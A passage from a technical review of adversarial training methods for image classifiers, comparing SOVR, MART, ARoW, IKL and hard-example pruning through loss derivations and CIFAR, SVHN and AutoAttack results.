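The difficult group is a fixed share of each batch, so it can include images that the network classifies correctly even under attack. Easy images keep their full cross-entropy, so no image drops out of training.

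Raising M steadily increased the average margin on the training images but also widened the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Raising c had the same two effects. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at M = 40. Using OVR for every image gave larger margins but lower robust accuracy than SOVR, so large training margins can also be a sign of overfitting.

### Results under AutoAttack

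The main comparison used ε = 8/255 and three runs per method. TSOVR combines SOVR with TRADES by applying the switched loss to the natural images and adding the usual KL term with λ = 6. The SVHN and CIFAR-100 experiments used PreActResNet-18, and the last column gives that network's natural accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Natural, CIFAR-10 |
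|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.0 | 51.9 | 45.6 | 23.7 | 81.6 |
| MART | 46.9 | 50.4 | 46.9 | 23.9 | 78.3 |
| MMA | 37.2 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 18.4 | 85.5 |
| GAIRAT | 37.7 | 41.8 | 37.6 | 19.8 | 78.7 |
| MAIL | 39.6 | 43.3 | 41.2 | 16.7 | 79.5 |
| EWAT | 48.2 | 51.6 | 47.6 | 23.5 | 82.8 |
| SOVR | 49.4 | 53.1 | 48.5 | 24.3 | 81.9 |
| TRADES | 48.8 | 52.9 | 49.4 | 23.2 | 82.5 |
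| TSOVR | 49.8 | 53.3 | 49.9 | 24.6 | 81.4 |

SOVR beat plain adversarial training by 0.6 to 2.9 points, with little change in natural accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the smaller CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy under 100-step PGD was only 50.9%, lower than any other method in the earlier table, so anyone choosing a loss by PGD accuracy would have rejected it. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was just 1.5 points lower than under PGD.

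SOVR's advantage over TRADES, which treats all images alike, is less clear. SOVR was 0.6 and 0.2 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 ahead on CIFAR-100, but 0.9 behind on SVHN. TSOVR was ahead of TRADES everywhere, by 0.4 to 1.4 points, but lost some natural accuracy.

The comparison may favour SOVR slightly. Kanai and colleagues searched a grid of values for M and c on the smaller CIFAR-10 network but mostly used published settings for the other methods' weights. They also stopped training early for all methods, based on PGD accuracy on the test images. MAIL's 39.6% is well below the 44.2% that its developers measured on a similar network, so its result depends on the set-up.

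The gain persisted in stronger training set-ups. With a million synthetic images and a WideResNet-28-10, SOVR reached 60.9%, compared with 59.3% for plain adversarial training and 60.1% for TRADES. With adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training, SOVR reached 56.0% and TSOVR 56.4%, compared with 55.0% and 55.6% for the same methods without OVR.

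In that last TSOVR run, however, M was 100, so every image received OVR, whether or not it was difficult. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the form of the loss. The peak at M = 40 in the other experiment suggests that the switch matters too, but a run with OVR on a random 40% of each batch would test that better.

### How far the diagnosis fits MART

Kanai and colleagues group MART with the weighted methods, but MART weights only the KL term. It removes most of the KL penalty on an easy image but keeps the full classification loss, so it lacks the mechanism that shrinks margins in GAIRAT and MAIL.

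On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, MART's average margin was 3.46, close to the 3.66 of plain adversarial training. Its histogram of margins still had a single peak near zero, and Kanai and colleagues warn that a few very large margins can hide such differences in the average. On CIFAR-100, MART's margins were clearly smaller than those of plain adversarial training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.2 points higher. On SVHN, its average margin was slightly larger and it was 1.3 points more accurate.

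The gradient-flow result does not cover MART either, because it compares OVR with weighted cross-entropy and leaves out the KL term. That term pulls the output on x̂ towards the output on x, which can hold down the margin on an image the network is unsure about. It may also make the logits change more slowly around the image, so that a smaller margin is enough. TRADES, whose KL term has no weight, also had two peaks close together, but it was more robust than plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

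Small margins may therefore explain part of the drop in MART's accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack, but the evidence is much weaker than for GAIRAT and MAIL. The training set-up also matters. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with the set-up from the MART paper, MART's accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.1%, compared with 36.9% for plain adversarial training and 42.2% for TRADES.

MART also did better against larger perturbations than its result at 8/255 would suggest. Using the smaller CIFAR-10 network, trained at 8/255, Kanai and colleagues measured 29.6% accuracy for MART under AutoAttack at ε = 12/255, compared with 28.6% for plain adversarial training. At 16/255, MART reached about 15%, compared with 13.6%. These differences are close to the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, MART led by 1.4 points at 12/255 and 1.9 points at 16/255, with much less variation between runs,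 although its average margin there was smaller.

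## 2022–2023: weighting by error under attack instead of clean error

MART multiplies its KL penalty by one minus the true-class probability on the natural image x, so it gives little weight to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently until they are attacked. If the true-class probability falls from 0.95 on x to 0.05 on the attacked image x̂, the weight is only 0.05. ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularization), introduced by Yang and colleagues, uses the probability on x̂ instead, which gives this image a weight of 0.95.

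### The ARoW loss

ARoW keeps MART's general form, a classification loss plus a weighted KL term, but changes both parts:

smoothed CE(p(x), y) + 2λ · KL(p(x)‖p(x̂)) · (1 − p_y(x̂))

The classification loss uses the natural image, as in TRADES, and adds label smoothing. Ordinary cross-entropy trains the network towards a probability of 1 for the true class. Label smoothing with parameter α lowers this target to 1 − α and spreads α evenly over all classes. With ten classes and α = 0.2, the value used on CIFAR-10, the target is 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of the other nine. Yang and colleagues added label smoothing because ordinary cross-entropy tends to make networks overconfident, and ARoW's weight depends on the predicted probabilities.

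The factor of 2 comes from the derivation and makes λ hard to compare across papers. For example, ARoW at λ = 3 multiplies the KL term by 6 before weighting, the same as TRADES at λ = 6.

### A bound on the robust risk

The derivation starts from the TRADES split of the robust risk into natural risk and boundary risk. Let z be a point in the ε-ball that gets a different answer from x, if there is any such point. Yang and colleagues prove that:

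R_rob ≤ R_nat + E[ 1[F(x) ≠ F(z)] · 1[p_y(z) < ½] ]

In outline, the proof has three steps:

1. Take an image that counts towards the boundary risk. The network classifies x correctly, but some point in the ball gets another answer. By definition z then also gets another answer, so F(z) ≠ F(x) = y.
2. Since the network misclassifies z, some wrong class has a higher probability there than the true class. The two probabilities add up to at most one, so p_y(z) is below ½ (ignoring exact ties).
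3. Both indicators therefore equal 1. The second term counts every image in the boundary risk and possibly some others, so it is an upper bound.

The extra images are misclassified ones whose answer can change, either to another wrong class or to the right class with a probability below ½. Neither change is possible with two classes, so the bound equals the robust risk in that case. With more classes, the bound is at least as tight as the corresponding bound without the second indicator, because that bound counts every image whose answer can change.

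Training needs a smooth version of each part:

| Part of the bound | Replacement in ARoW |
|---|---|
| The point z | x̂, found by PGD on the KL divergence or the cross-entropy |
| 1[F(x) ≠ y] | Label-smoothed cross-entropy on x |
| 1[F(x) ≠ F(z)] | λ · KL(p(x)‖p(x̂)) |
| 1[p_y(z) < ½] | 2 · (1 − p_y(x̂)) |

The last replacement preserves the bound, because 2 · (1 − p_y) is never negative and is above 1 whenever p_y is below ½. The KL replacement does not, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If an attack moves a two-class output from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the answer changes but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. No fixed λ can restore the bound, because the probabilities can be arbitrarily close to even. Yang and colleagues kept the KL divergence so that ARoW would resemble TRADES, and left finding a better substitute to future work. PGD may also fail to find a point that changes the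 answer. The theorem therefore motivates the form of the loss but guarantees nothing about a network trained with it.

### The three worked examples

With λ = 3 for ARoW and λ = 6 for MART and TRADES, all three losses multiply the KL divergence by 6 before applying any weight.

| | A (safe) | B (right until attacked) | C (misclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART weight, 1 − p_y(x) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
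| ARoW weight, 1 − p_y(x̂) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| KL penalty in TRADES | 0.307 | 1.251 | 0.432 |
| KL penalty in MART | 0.015 | 0.375 | 0.346 |
| KL penalty in ARoW | 0.046 | 0.751 | 0.389 |

Compared with MART, ARoW mainly increases the penalty on B, the image that the attack pushes across the boundary. B's share of the total penalty rises from 51% to 63%, and C's falls from 47% to 33%. Compared with TRADES, ARoW lowers A's share from 15% to 4% and raises C's from 22% to 33%.

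ARoW's weight cannot exceed one, so at these settings ARoW penalizes robust images less than TRADES does and penalizes no image more. The paper's title refers to more regularization on less robust samples, which is true relative to robust samples but not relative to TRADES.

The new weight also brings the label into the training signal on x̂. Under TRADES, the KL term only pulls the output on x̂ towards the output on x. In ARoW, raising p_y(x̂) also shrinks the weight, so the upward push on the true-class logit of x̂ is:

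2λ · (1 − p_y(x̂)) · [p_y(x) − p_y(x̂) + KL · p_y(x̂)]

This gives 0.13 for A, 1.38 for B and 0.58 for C. In MART at λ = 6, the boosted cross-entropy and the KL term together push C's true-class logit up by 1.95. ARoW therefore pushes much less on the adversarial version of a misclassified image, though its classification loss also trains directly on the natural version.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

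Yang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 three times with each method, using ε = 8/255 and ten-step PGD. They averaged the network's parameters over the later part of training to reduce robust overfitting. One method they compared against is HAT (helper-based adversarial training), which extends TRADES with extra training points twice as far from x as x̂. These points are labeled by an ordinarily trained network and are meant to keep margins from becoming needlessly large. All figures are percentages.

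| Method | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, natural | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.02 | 57.50 | 53.98 | 62.20 | 32.27 | 28.66 |
| GAIRAT | 85.44 | 67.27 | 46.41 | 62.25 | 30.55 | 24.19 |
| TRADES | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 | 62.23 | 33.45 | 29.07 |
| HAT | 86.98 | 56.81 | 54.63 | 60.42 | 33.75 | 29.42 |
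| MART | 83.17 | 57.84 | 51.84 | 59.76 | 33.37 | 29.68 |
| ARoW | 87.65 | 58.38 | 55.15 | 62.38 | 34.74 | 30.42 |

On CIFAR-10, ARoW was 0.8 points ahead of TRADES under AutoAttack and 1.8 points ahead in natural accuracy. GAIRAT led by almost nine points under PGD-20 but came last under AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, MART was 2.1 points behind plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but 0.6 points ahead of TRADES on CIFAR-100, where its natural accuracy was 2.5 points lower than that of TRADES.

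ARoW's lead over TRADES on SVHN is uncertain. Under AutoAttack, ResNet-18 networks scored 51.9% when trained with ARoW and 51.1% when trained with TRADES. This 0.8-point gap is smaller than the standard error of the TRADES figure, which was 0.9 points.

Extra data eliminated ARoW's advantage over HAT. With 500,000 unlabelled images and a WideResNet-28-10, ARoW scored 60.91% and HAT 60.96%. A TRADES network with the same activation function and parameter averaging scored 60.57%. ARoW is simpler to use than HAT because it needs no second network.

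### The weight and label smoothing

ARoW differs from TRADES in both its weight and its label smoothing, so Yang and colleagues tested all four combinations on CIFAR-10 with the same large network.

| Loss | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 |
| TRADES with label smoothing | 86.33 | 57.45 | 54.66 |
| ARoW without label smoothing | 86.83 | 58.34 | 55.01 |
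| ARoW with label smoothing | 87.65 | 58.38 | 55.15 |

Adding the weight raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points without label smoothing and by 0.5 points with it. Label smoothing added 0.35 points to TRADES and 0.14 to ARoW, so most of the total gain of 0.84 points comes from the weight. A weaker average penalty probably doesn't explain the gain, because lowering λ in TRADES normally raises natural accuracy but reduces robust accuracy, and here both rose.

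ARoW's gain in robustness depends on parameter averaging. Without it, ARoW scored 52.95% under AutoAttack and TRADES 53.16%, a difference within the noise. ARoW's natural accuracy was still 2.1 points higher, at 87.60% against 85.48%. Yang and colleagues suggest that ARoW's changing weights make the averaged versions of the network more diverse, which would make averaging more useful, but they did not test this separately.

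All these figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on the test images.

### A test with the opposite weight

Yang and colleagues also tried CoW (confidence weighted regularization), whose weight is almost the reverse of MART's. CoW has the same form as ARoW but multiplies the KL term by p_y(x). Its weights for A, B and C are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.20, so misclassified images get the smallest weight.

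They derived CoW from a second bound on the robust risk, but the proof has a gap because it assumes that the true class has a probability above ½ whenever the network classifies x correctly. With three or more classes, the network can classify an image correctly while giving the true class a probability of only 0.4. If an attack changes the network's answer on such an image, the image adds 1 to the boundary risk but only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the supposed upper bound.

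The loss worked well all the same. These are CIFAR-10 results under the separate attacks that make up AutoAttack:

| Method | Natural | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARoW | 87.65 | 56.37 | 55.17 | 56.69 | 63.50 |
| CoW | 88.53 | 56.15 | 54.79 | 56.67 | 61.88 |
| MART | 83.17 | 56.30 | 51.87 | 51.28 | 58.59 |

The three methods were almost level under the cross-entropy attack, but MART fell behind by about three points under APGD-DLR and about five under FAB. This adds to the evidence that cross-entropy attacks overestimate MART's robustness.

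Yang and colleagues conclude that MART's weight may be suboptimal. The comparison with CoW cannot establish that, because CoW also replaces MART's boosted cross-entropy on x̂ with smoothed cross-entropy on x. The small gap between CoW and ARoW is more informative, since those two losses differ only in the weight and λ. Under APGD-DLR, the strongest of the four attacks on both networks, ARoW led CoW by only 0.4 points, and CoW had the higher natural accuracy. If nearly opposite weights give nearly the same result, the choice of which images to emphasise cannot matter much in this set-up.

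### Choosing λ

For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues mostly used published settings for the older methods. They set λ to 6 for TRADES on all four datasets. For ARoW, they set it to 3 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 4 on CIFAR-100 and 6 on Fashion-MNIST. A comparison at one value of λ can mislead, so they also varied λ. The following results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Loss | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
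|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 82.41 | 52.68 | 49.63 |
| ARoW, λ = 2.5 | 85.30 | 53.80 | 49.66 |
| ARoW, λ = 3 | 84.65 | 54.23 | 50.11 |
| ARoW, λ = 4 | 83.73 | 54.20 | 50.55 |
| ARoW, λ = 5 | 82.53 | 55.08 | 51.33 |

ARoW had 2.9 points more natural accuracy than TRADES at the same robust accuracy, and 1.7 points more robust accuracy at about the same natural accuracy. On the larger network, ARoW's curve of natural against robust accuracy, plotted for several values of λ, lay above those of TRADES and HAT throughout. These curves are better evidence for ARoW than the single-λ comparison, because a different balance between the two kinds of accuracy cannot explain them.

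Anyone repeating the experiments should check the scale of λ, because the commands that Yang and colleagues published for ResNet-18 set it to 7, which may already include the factor of 2. Half of 7 is 3.5, a value they used in several ResNet-18 experiments. For CIFAR-100, their code generates x̂ with the cross-entropy attack instead of the KL attack to keep training stable.

### Which images and classes gained

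Yang and colleagues tested whether the weight helps vulnerable images. They grouped the CIFAR-10 test images by the probability that a plainly trained robust network assigned to the true class when shown their adversarial versions, then counted how many images in each group withstood ten-step PGD under each of the two losses.

| True-class probability on x̂ | Robust with TRADES | Robust with ARoW | Gain |
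|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 317 | 357 | 40 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 945 | 1,008 | 63 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 969 | 1,027 | 58 |
| Above 0.7 | 3,524 | 3,529 | 5 |

Nearly all the gain came from images outside the most robust group, as intended. The result for the hardest images was different in a similar comparison with MART under AutoAttack. ARoW gained 136 images in the 0.3 to 0.5 group but lost two in the group below 0.3. Its advantage over MART was therefore mostly on images near the decision boundary.

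ARoW also narrowed the differences between classes. Compared with TRADES, it raised worst-class natural accuracy from 67.1% to 74.5% and worst-class robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 27.1% to 31.1%. HAT had a higher average accuracy than TRADES but lower worst-class accuracy, at 65.4% natural and 24.2% robust. The standard deviation of robust accuracy across the ten classes fell only slightly, from 17.0 points with TRADES to 15.7 with ARoW.

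Cats, the hardest class, gained 9.2 points of natural accuracy and 4.1 points under PGD-20. But harder classes did not consistently gain more. Ships, an easy class, had the largest gain in robust accuracy, 7.8 points, while dogs lost 1.4 points and frogs lost 4.2. Yang and colleagues did not design ARoW to even out accuracy across classes, and they call this effect an unexpected by-product.

### Independent evidence

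Other researchers have repeated parts of this comparison, with different results for MART. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports AutoAttack accuracy for retrained WideResNet-34-10 networks. On CIFAR-10, MART scored 49.1% and TRADES 51.8%. On CIFAR-100, MART scored 24.9% and TRADES 26.9%, with almost the same natural accuracy. MART had beaten TRADES on CIFAR-100 in the ARoW paper, so their order on that dataset evidently depends on the training set-up.

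Independent tests of ARoW itself are harder to find. The closest is in *MLS-Bench*, where five AI systems each designed an adversarial training loss. One of them, Qwen 3.6 Plus, chose this:

CE(p(x), y) + w · CE(p(x̂), y) + 6w · KL(p(x)‖p(x̂)), with w = 1 − p_y(x̂)

The KL term and its weight match ARoW's at λ = 3. The loss also weights a cross-entropy on x̂, as GAIRAT and MAIL do, but its natural cross-entropy is unweighted, so safe images still contribute to training. Of the five AI-designed losses, this one did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and worst on MNIST. Expert reviewers of the designs concluded that the weighting helps on harder problems with many classes but destabilises training on an easy dataset. That is plausible, but the losses also differed in other ways, so the ranking does not isolate the weighting's effect.

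### Redesigning the KL term

Another line of work changed the divergence itself. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that the KL term has the same gradients as a sum of two simpler losses:

¼ Σ_{j,k} p_j(x) p_k(x) · (Δ_jk(x) − Δ_jk(x̂))² − Σ_k p_k(x) log p_k(x̂)

Here Δ_jk is the difference between the logits of classes j and k. The first part is a weighted squared error that changes only the output on x, moving its logit differences towards those on x̂. The second part is a cross-entropy that uses the output on x as a soft label and changes only the output on x̂.

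The squared error weights each pair of classes by the product of their predicted probabilities on x. If the network misclassifies x, the pairs that include the wrong answer get the most weight. For image C, with probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the pair of wrong classes has a weight of 0.07, while the pair made up of the true class and the third class has a weight of 0.02. Cui and colleagues argue that this weighting lets hard examples and outliers mislead training.

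Their improved KL loss (IKL) computes the weights from the average output over all training images of the true class. If that average were (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the two weights for C would swap, becoming 0.02 and 0.07. IKL also lets the squared error change the output on x̂, which the original KL term does not. They tested the changes one at a time on CIFAR-100, starting from TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation and an ε that grows during training.

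| Divergence term | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87 | 30.29 |
| Two-part form with the same gradients | 62.54 | 30.20 |
| Squared error also trains the output on x̂ | 62.69 | 30.42 |
| Class-average weights added (IKL) | 65.76 | 31.91 |

Almost all the improvement came from the class averages, which added 1.5 points under AutoAttack and 3.1 points of natural accuracy. With 50 million synthetic images, IKL beat the same approach with an ordinary KL term by only 0.35 points under AutoAttack. IKL does not directly contradict ARoW, because IKL's weights determine which pairs of classes count within an image, not how much the image counts. But its results suggest that the network's own output on a hard image is a poor guide for training on that image.

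Later proposals changed the divergence in other ways. *D2R* (2025) combines KL with a squared error, measured against the outputs of a separate guide network, because KL is more sensitive to small changes in probability. *RegMix* (2025) takes a two-way KL penalty from mutual learning, in which two networks learn from each other's outputs, and applies it within a single network. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) changes the attack instead, arguing that attacks that maximise cross-entropy or a divergence mostly suppress the true-class logit and typically fail to distort the network's output as a whole. Its alternative uses Fisher geometry, in which the KL divergence between two very similar outputs acts approximately as a distance.

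### Learning the weights or taking them from other signals

MART and ARoW both fix the formula for the weight in advance. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) instead learns the weights by optimisation. It trains the network against both the worst alteration of each image and the worst choice of weights across images. Most of the reported improvement came from vulnerable examples.

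*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (2023) applies an adaptive weight to training with few labels and adds knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The method clearly beat RST and UAT++ when labels were scarce, but the result doesn't separate the effect of the weight from that of distillation.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, though its weight does not measure misclassification. Its method, HICAT, gives each image a score b between −1 and 1 for how strongly the background biases the network's prediction. The score sets the weights of two loss terms, (1 − b)/2 for one and 1 − |b| for the other. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.99% with fixed weights, 53.73% with one score per class and 54.56% with a score for each image.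 Individual weights may have done better than class averages because scores varied considerably within each CIFAR-10 class. Cui and colleagues found instead that class averages did better for the weights inside the KL term.

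## 2021–2026: evidence that the hardest examples should count less

MART, GAIRAT, MAIL and ARoW all give difficult examples more weight than easy ones. Over the same years, other researchers found that robust accuracy often improves when a network fits its hardest training images less closely or stops training on them. They attribute this to memorisation, in which a network learns the label of one image without learning anything that helps it classify others.

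### Memorised labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones to test how much an adversarially trained network can memorise (*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*). Plain adversarial training failed to converge, but TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the natural and the adversarial training images. This counts against the claim used to justify GAIRAT, that networks lack the capacity to fit every image.

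Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the usual training target, which assigns a probability of 1 to the true class for every adversarial example. This target is unreasonable for an image close to the decision boundary, so even a correct label acts like noise. They found no robust overfitting at small ε, where the target is more reasonable. The order of the training images by adversarial loss was also similar for two networks trained with different seeds (Kendall correlation 0.85), so difficulty seems to depend largely on the images themselves.

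Their remedy, temporal ensembling, adds a penalty to the adversarial cross-entropy:

CE(p(x̂), y) + w · ‖p(x̂) − p̄‖²

Here p̄ is a running average of the network's past outputs on the natural image, and w rises to 30 during training. If the network has never learned an image, p̄ gives the true class a low probability and holds the network back from fitting the label. Dong and colleagues compared this with uniform label smoothing and with co-teaching, in which two networks filter the training images for each other and drop those that look mislabelled. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

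| Method | Natural, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.75 | 47.74 | 41.84 |
| Uniform label smoothing | 82.68 | 49.02 | 44.39 |
| Co-teaching | 81.94 | 49.60 | 48.49 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.35 | 50.59 | 49.62 |

Dropping images improved robust accuracy by 1.9 points even with early stopping, and keeping them but softening their targets improved it by 2.9 points. Both methods reduced natural accuracy.

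Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, measured memorisation more directly. An image's memorisation value is the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability when it is left out. They called images with a value above 0.15 atypical, and about 40% of the CIFAR-100 training images met this threshold. As adversarial training fitted these images, natural accuracy on similar test images rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed at about 10%.

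Including the atypical images also lowered accuracy on the typical ones. A ResNet-18 trained without the atypical images classified 92% of typical test images correctly, and 52% under attack. With all of them included, it finished training at 85% and 44%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the harmful images are those that resemble another class, as when a plate looks like an apple. They found no such harm in ordinary training.

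They also tested MART on the two groups of test images, using PGD. On CIFAR-100, it was 3.2 points more robust than plain adversarial training on typical images and 2.4 points more robust on atypical ones, but its natural accuracy was lower on both. On 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet, its robustness gain came entirely from atypical images. MART therefore does not consistently help the examples it was designed for, and PGD probably overstates its robustness in both cases.

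### Changing the two parts of TRADES separately

Dropping an image removes its whole loss. In *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023), Ge, Li and colleagues instead changed the weights of the cross-entropy and KL terms of TRADES one at a time. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by a running average of p_y(x̂), the true-class probability under attack, and labeled the lowest 30% hard and the highest 30% easy. From epoch 50, when the learning rate first fell, they changed one term's weight for one group and kept the usual weights, 1 for cross-entropy and 6 for KL, for all other images.

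| Change | On the hard group | On the easy group |
|---|---|---|
| More cross-entropy on x | Higher natural accuracy, severe robust overfitting | Little effect |
| Less cross-entropy on x | Less robust overfitting, much lower natural accuracy | Little effect |
| Smaller KL multiplier | Larger gain in natural accuracy for the robustness lost | Poorer exchange |
| Larger KL multiplier | Poorer exchange | Larger gain in robustness for the natural accuracy lost |

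Ge and colleagues concluded that hard images should get a smaller KL penalty and easy images a larger one. They give each image its own trade-off parameter according to its rank r among M images, with the hardest at r = 1:

λ_i = λ_min + (λ_max − λ_min) · (r − 1)/(M − 1)

This reverses the order of the weights in MART and ARoW. The table compares the KL term's multipliers on the three worked examples, treating them as the whole dataset and using λ_min = 1 and λ_max = 15, one of the settings Ge and colleagues tried.

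| Method | A (safe) | B (right until attacked) | C (misclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART, λ = 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| ARoW, λ = 3 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Ge and colleagues | 15 | 8 | 1 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their version of TRADES gave a better balance of natural and robust accuracy than a fixed λ. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-20, which can overstate it. They also tried the idea in one-step adversarial training, giving easy images a larger attack step and hard images a smaller one. Adding this to GradAlign, a method that stabilises one-step training, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.4% to 40.6% and natural accuracy from 76.0% to 76.5%.

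Yang and colleagues reported gains over TRADES with ARoW, which follows the opposite rule. The two methods also differ in that ARoW's weight brings the label into the training signal on x̂, whereas a rank does not. The order of the KL weights may matter less than either paper suggests, since ARoW and CoW performed almost equally well with nearly opposite weights.

### Training on the easiest or hardest images alone

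Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average adversarial loss over all epochs. They trained ResNet-18 networks on the easiest 10,000 images, the hardest 10,000 or a random 10,000, with equal numbers from each class. Training on the easiest images caused no robust overfitting. Networks trained on the hardest images barely beat guessing on the test set, even with a longer schedule or a different optimiser.

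When a network trained on the full dataset, its loss on the hardest groups of images fell fastest late in training, as its robust accuracy on the test set was getting worse. This timing suggests that fitting the hard images causes the overfitting, though other things also change when the learning rate falls.

Liu and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem for linear classifiers. If the training data remain separable under attack, a classifier trained on an easier group has a lower robust test error, and the gap grows with ε. For more general networks, they derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that rises with the difficulty of the training images. In their ResNet-18 experiments, the estimated upper bound on this constant was 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as on the easiest. This bound is a loose measure of vulnerability because it also depends on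 the scale of the logits.

They still advise against simply removing hard images. When they added images in order of difficulty, from the easiest 10,000 to the full 50,000, robust accuracy kept improving as long as they used early stopping.

### Pruning the hardest images

Lee and colleagues judged removal more favourably in a paper they submitted in December 2022 and published in a journal in February 2025.

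They measured an image's difficulty by counting how often the network misclassified it during training. For CIFAR-10, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 with ten-step PGD and removed either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images. They measured robustness with A³ (adaptive auto attack), a more efficient alternative to AutoAttack.

| Training images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, A³ |
|---|---|---|
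| All 50,000 | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered natural accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing the same number of easy images lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points, so having fewer images does not explain the gain. When Lee and colleagues varied the share of hard images removed, robust accuracy rose until the share reached about 20%, then began to fall. The best share depended on ε, and the benefit was smaller when ε was smaller.

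In these graded experiments, the network trained on all the images for 90 of its 110 epochs, so the hard images had already influenced it when pruning began, just before the learning rate fell. A separate experiment removed the 5,000 hardest images from the start. Robust accuracy at the end of training was 48.8%, compared with 46.1% for the full dataset.

Giving those 5,000 images random labels instead left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 45.7%, but cut natural accuracy from 86.8% to 82.3%. Their correct labels therefore improved natural accuracy but had little effect on robustness.

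Two other results limit the case for pruning. Removing the hardest 10% of examples raised accuracy under A³ from 51.80% to 52.56% but lowered it under PGD from 56.44% to 56.18%. The small gain and its dependence on the attack may help explain why Liu and colleagues saw no benefit from removal once they stopped training early.

Hard images are unevenly distributed across classes, so removing them also changes the balance between classes. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% of images overall raised accuracy under A³ from 54.08% to 54.64%, while removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it only to 54.22%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the change in class balance.

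Lee and colleagues also trained networks on each group of 10,000 images alone:

| Training images | Natural accuracy, ordinary training | Natural accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46 | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

Ordinary training worked almost equally well on both groups. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave a robust accuracy of 8.68%, below the 10% a network would get by always giving the same answer. The uneven mix of classes could have contributed, although Liu and colleagues found a similar failure with balanced classes. At ε = 2/255, training on the hardest images gave 22.5% robust accuracy, so the failure depends on the strength of the attack as well as on the images.

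### Robust, non-robust and memorisation features

Lee and colleagues explain these results with a simplified two-class problem, where the label y is +1 or −1. Each input has three types of feature, all with random noise around their means:

| Feature | Mean in a normal example | Mean in a hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | ηy | Always zero |
| Non-robust (d of them) | βηy | βηy |
| Memorisation | Always zero | ηy in training, βηy in testing |

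The attacker can shift each feature by ε, where βη < ε < η, so an attack can reverse the average signal of a non-robust feature but not of a robust one. The memorisation feature represents details specific to a training image. It looks robust during training, but on new images it is as fragile as a non-robust feature.

Suppose adversarial training uses m normal and n hard examples. A linear classifier then gives the non-robust features no weight, the robust feature a weight of m/√(m² + n²) and the memorisation feature a weight of n/√(m² + n²). With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, these weights are 0.97 and 0.24. Lee and colleagues prove that as n grows:

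- Natural and robust accuracy both fall on normal test examples.
- Natural accuracy rises on hard test examples, but robust accuracy falls.

This matches the pruning results, including the loss of natural accuracy when the hard images are gone. But the theorems assume much of what they are meant to explain, since hard examples in the model have no robust feature. They also require the classifier to add a nonzero constant b to the weighted features. In the proof, hard examples lower accuracy on normal ones only because they shrink the weight on the robust feature relative to b. If b were zero, a natural choice when the two classes are symmetric, neither accuracy would depend on n.

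The main experimental support for the memorisation feature comes from the 5,000 hardest images. A network trained on them classified up to 100% of their adversarial versions correctly, while a network that had never seen them classified none correctly. Networks still largely recognised easy images they had not trained on. Lee and colleagues chose the hard images for being repeatedly misclassified, which partly explains the contrast.

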